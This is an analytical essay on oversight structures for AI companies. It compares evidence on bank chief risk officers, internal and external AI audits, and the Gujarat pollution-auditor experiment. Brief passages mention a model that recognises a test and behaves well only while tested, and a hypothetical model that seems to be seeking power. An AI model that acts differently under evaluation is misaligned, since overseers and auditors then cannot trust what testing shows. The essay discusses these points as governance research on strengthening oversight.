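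Before the 2008 financial crisis, many American banks had a chief risk officer, an executive who watches for dangers across the whole bank. Traders and other executives could earn large bonuses from bets that usually paid off but occasionally lost a fortune, so the risk officer often had to restrain people who brought in more money.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether the risk officer's standing made a difference. They studied 72 of the 100 largest bank holding companies and built an index from six facts about each. Four concerned the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concerned the board's risk committee: whether any independent member had finance experience, and whether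 the committee met more often than those at other banks.

Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008, higher profits relative to their assets, and smaller share price falls on their worst days. In the wider sample, from 1995 to 2010, banks had a risk officer in about 80 percent of the yearly observations, but the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about 20 percent. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite an earlier finding that mortgage lenders had fewer defaults when their risk managers earned a larger share of top executives' pay.

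These comparisons do not prove that senior risk officers made banks safer, because a cautious bank might both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation, since banks hit hard in the Russian crisis of 1998 still had weaker risk management over the following decade. Further tests led them to conclude that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, but they admitted that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

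The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a better test possible. It required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already complied. Risk fell across the industry after the law, but neither the committees nor the officers appeared to be the cause. Weak evidence suggested that appointing a risk officer increased risk. A second test compared banks just above and below the size thresholds. In their later journal article, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2023) said that too few banks were close to $50 billion to run this test for risk officers, but they reached the same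 overall conclusion. Stulz and Tompkins likewise report that setting up a board risk committee does not reduce a bank's risk on average.

Appointing risk officers may have led some banks to take more risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examined why banks bought more new and complex derivatives after making these appointments. It suggests that many risk officers wanted the best return for a given risk, which made the new products attractive. It also suggests that having a risk officer made other bank staff feel freer to take risks, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

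The two sets of findings are compatible because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how important the risk officer was, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether the bank had one. A bank can obey the law by hiring a risk officer whom traders ignore. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, who found that bank shares did better in 2007 and 2008 if the risk officer reported to the board, but that having a risk committee made no difference.

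The evidence from banks moderately supports making an AI company's head of safety one of its most senior executives, with direct access to the board. It gives almost no support to creating a safety post or committee without changing anything else. Similarly, moving compliance staff out of the legal department does little good if their new boss also wants the deal or if nobody listens to them. A new head of safety could also do harm if engineers began to assume that dangers were somebody else's job.

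### Internal audit at AI companies

In the Three Lines Model, internal audit reviews the work of a company's other risk reviewers. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI companies should adopt this check partly because directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. The chief risk officer gives the board an estimate of how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit advises it on how far to trust that estimate.

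The auditors could check which dangers the company never tests for and whether its tests predict what a model does in real use. They could join staff discussions of test results and challenge interpretations that suit the company. Schuett also wants them to check whether a company is following the intent of its safety framework or only meeting its formal requirements, since a pause would be so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate.

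Internal audit could sometimes delay a launch, though it could not veto one. Schuett gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI spent six months testing and improving before release. If internal auditors had found serious flaws in the company's methods, they would presumably have told the board. The board might then have ordered an investigation and had the staff repeat the assessment, delaying the release by weeks or months. Such a delay depends on the auditors looking at the right time and the directors being willing to act.

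A worried employee could go to the auditors, which is quicker. In Schuett's example, an engineer thinks a model is beginning to seek power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer. The engineer could tell internal audit, which does not work for the research lead and can take the matter to the board without sensitive information leaving the company.

Schuett concedes that auditors would annoy busy people and slow decisions down. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, regardless of formal reporting lines. Few people know both auditing and advanced AI, and an auditor without technical knowledge may approve a bad test because the paperwork is in order. Schuett therefore also wants outside reviewers.

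In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) work out the practical details and distinguish audits by what the auditors examine.

| Type of audit | What the auditors examine | Effect on a particular launch |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities are sound and safeguards block harmful answers | Can hold up the release directly |
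| System | Security, access controls, monitoring and the response to incidents | Usually happens outside the release process |
| Governance | Who makes decisions, how concerns reach the board and whether executives can override the rules | Does not hold up a release, but can expose a bad process |

Audits of models are the only kind that "directly" gate releases, which Gomez and colleagues consider a drawback. These audits are also the most expensive and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards.

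Using internal audit to hold up releases creates a further problem. Once auditors approve individual models, they become one of the controls that internal audit is supposed to check, so somebody else has to check them. It would be cleaner to give a separate reviewer the power over launches and have the auditors examine how that reviewer uses it.

System audits would mostly find failures after they had begun, but that can still be valuable. An auditor who asked for a list of every way to access Anthropic's models and tested the biological-weapons filters on each might have found much sooner that the filters were off on the contractors' platforms.

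### Audits by outsiders

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes giving more of this work to outsiders. Independent auditors would examine whole companies, including how they use unreleased models internally and how they make decisions about safety. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain from a larger market for audits. That is a reason to look closely at the details, but these contributors also have more experience of the work than almost anyone else.

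One proposal for outside audits defines four levels of assurance. The first is about as good as the best current practice. At the second, which is the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on what the company tells them and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels, so for now outside auditors would still depend partly on the company's good faith.

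New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and an auditor's conclusions would lapse if the facts behind them changed. These reviews could produce a warning before a launch, but the auditor could not stop the launch. Brundage and colleagues look to customers and insurers to put pressure on companies. They want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, particularly for health and defence. If a public hospital could not buy an unaudited model, an auditor could block that sale by refusing to approve the model. The company could still release the same model to everybody else. An auditor could stop a general release only if the law required the auditor's approval, as it does for a public company's accounts.

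The proposal by Brundage and colleagues is strongest on checking the auditors, when compared with the Gujarat experiment. It would create an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the regulator Congress set up after Enron. It is less definite about who chooses and pays the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between companies and audit firms. They say only that alternative ways of paying auditors "should also be urgently explored". Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could stay with a client and penalised false reports, but auditors still misreported nearly a third of readings while the plants chose and paid them. An independent fund that collects fees from AI companies and assigns the auditors would be closer to what worked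 in Gujarat.

### The cost in information and speed

The usual objection to separating reviewers from product teams, as in the debate over lawyers, is that they know less and take longer. Whether separation is still better depends partly on how many hazards each reviewer notices and how many of those they push as far as necessary. Suppose, using invented figures, that an embedded reviewer notices 80 percent of serious hazards but pushes only half of those far enough, while a separate reviewer notices 60 percent and pushes 90 percent of those far enough. The embedded reviewer deals with 40 percent of the hazards and the separate one with 54 percent. Separation would be a mistake only if the separate reviewer noticed fewer than about 44 percent.

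In the Gujarat experiment, assigned auditors filed much more accurate reports than auditors picked by the plants. There was also no sign that the new rules delayed audits, since 70 percent of plants under them filed an audit each year, compared with 74 percent of other plants one year and 64 percent the next. But a pollution auditor needs little more than a sample from the chimney, while a safety tester has to know what to look for and may learn it from informal conversations with engineers. Moore and colleagues gave all participants the same information, so their experiments cannot show whether an insider's extra knowledge makes up for the bias.

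Evidence from banks suggests that a company does not always have to choose between a reviewer's independence and their access to information. The risk officers worked inside the banks, and those with higher rank and pay relative to their colleagues were associated with smaller losses. An AI company could similarly give a reviewer seniority while keeping them beside the engineers, where they would lose no information.

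Gomez and colleagues recognize that in-house auditors can learn how staff actually follow a procedure, while an outside firm may see only the written version. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented its risks and its rules for handling incidents but had not repaired known weaknesses in its software. An auditor who read only the documents would have missed those unrepaired weaknesses. Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. The most sensitive material can stay with the insiders, or outsiders can see it for a limited time under supervision, as Apollo Research did when OpenAI let it read some of the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

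Speed is a more serious problem. Even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks, according to Gomez and colleagues, while major AI models come out about every 110 days. An audit that began when a model was finished would take up between a third and a half of the time until the next one. Auditors can avoid some of this delay by examining security and decision-making before the model is ready, leaving only tests of the model itself for the end. Rushing a release can also hurt the company. Schuett notes that Alphabet's market value dropped by $100 billion after Google's chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration, though one day's fall in the stock market is weak evidence of what a rushed release usually costs.

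### Where the comparison with AI is weakest

Two competent teams that measure the sulphur dioxide from a chimney should get nearly the same number, and the law sets the limit. The result of a test of an AI model's hacking ability depends much more on who runs it. If one team cannot get a model to break into hospital computers and a second team can, the first may have been lenient, or it may have had worse tools or less time. Paying testers to agree with the second team could therefore penalise honest testers, and if both teams used the same poor method, it would reward them for making the same mistake. Schuett adds that a model which recognises a test might behave well only during the test, which could mislead both teams.

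Weak standards also leave more room for sincere bias. Moore and colleagues deliberately gave the auditors cases that the accounting rules did not settle, and AI reviewers face such cases all the time. The laboratory finding may therefore apply more strongly to AI than to ordinary accounting, while the remedy from Gujarat works less well.

Repeated checks would still be useful for questions with a definite answer, such as whether staff ran a required test, whether the safety filters were on, and whether the logs match the report. A company could also look for the pattern that revealed misreporting by Gujarat's auditors. If results for one product after another fall just short of the threshold that would require stronger safeguards, someone should rerun those tests.

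Good AI reviewers will be harder to identify than good risk managers at banks. The financial crisis exposed weak risk management at dozens of banks within two years, so researchers could compare them. AI catastrophes should be much rarer, so a reviewer who approves ten dangerous models may have the same record as one who approves ten safe ones. Companies would have to judge reviewers by how they work, or plant known faults and see who finds them.

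Gujarat's plants cleaned up because the regulator could act on the auditors' reports by fining plants, closing them or having their electricity cut off. American regulators generally have no comparable power over the release of an AI model. More truthful reports would give a better idea of the danger to executives and directors, who could still decide to launch.
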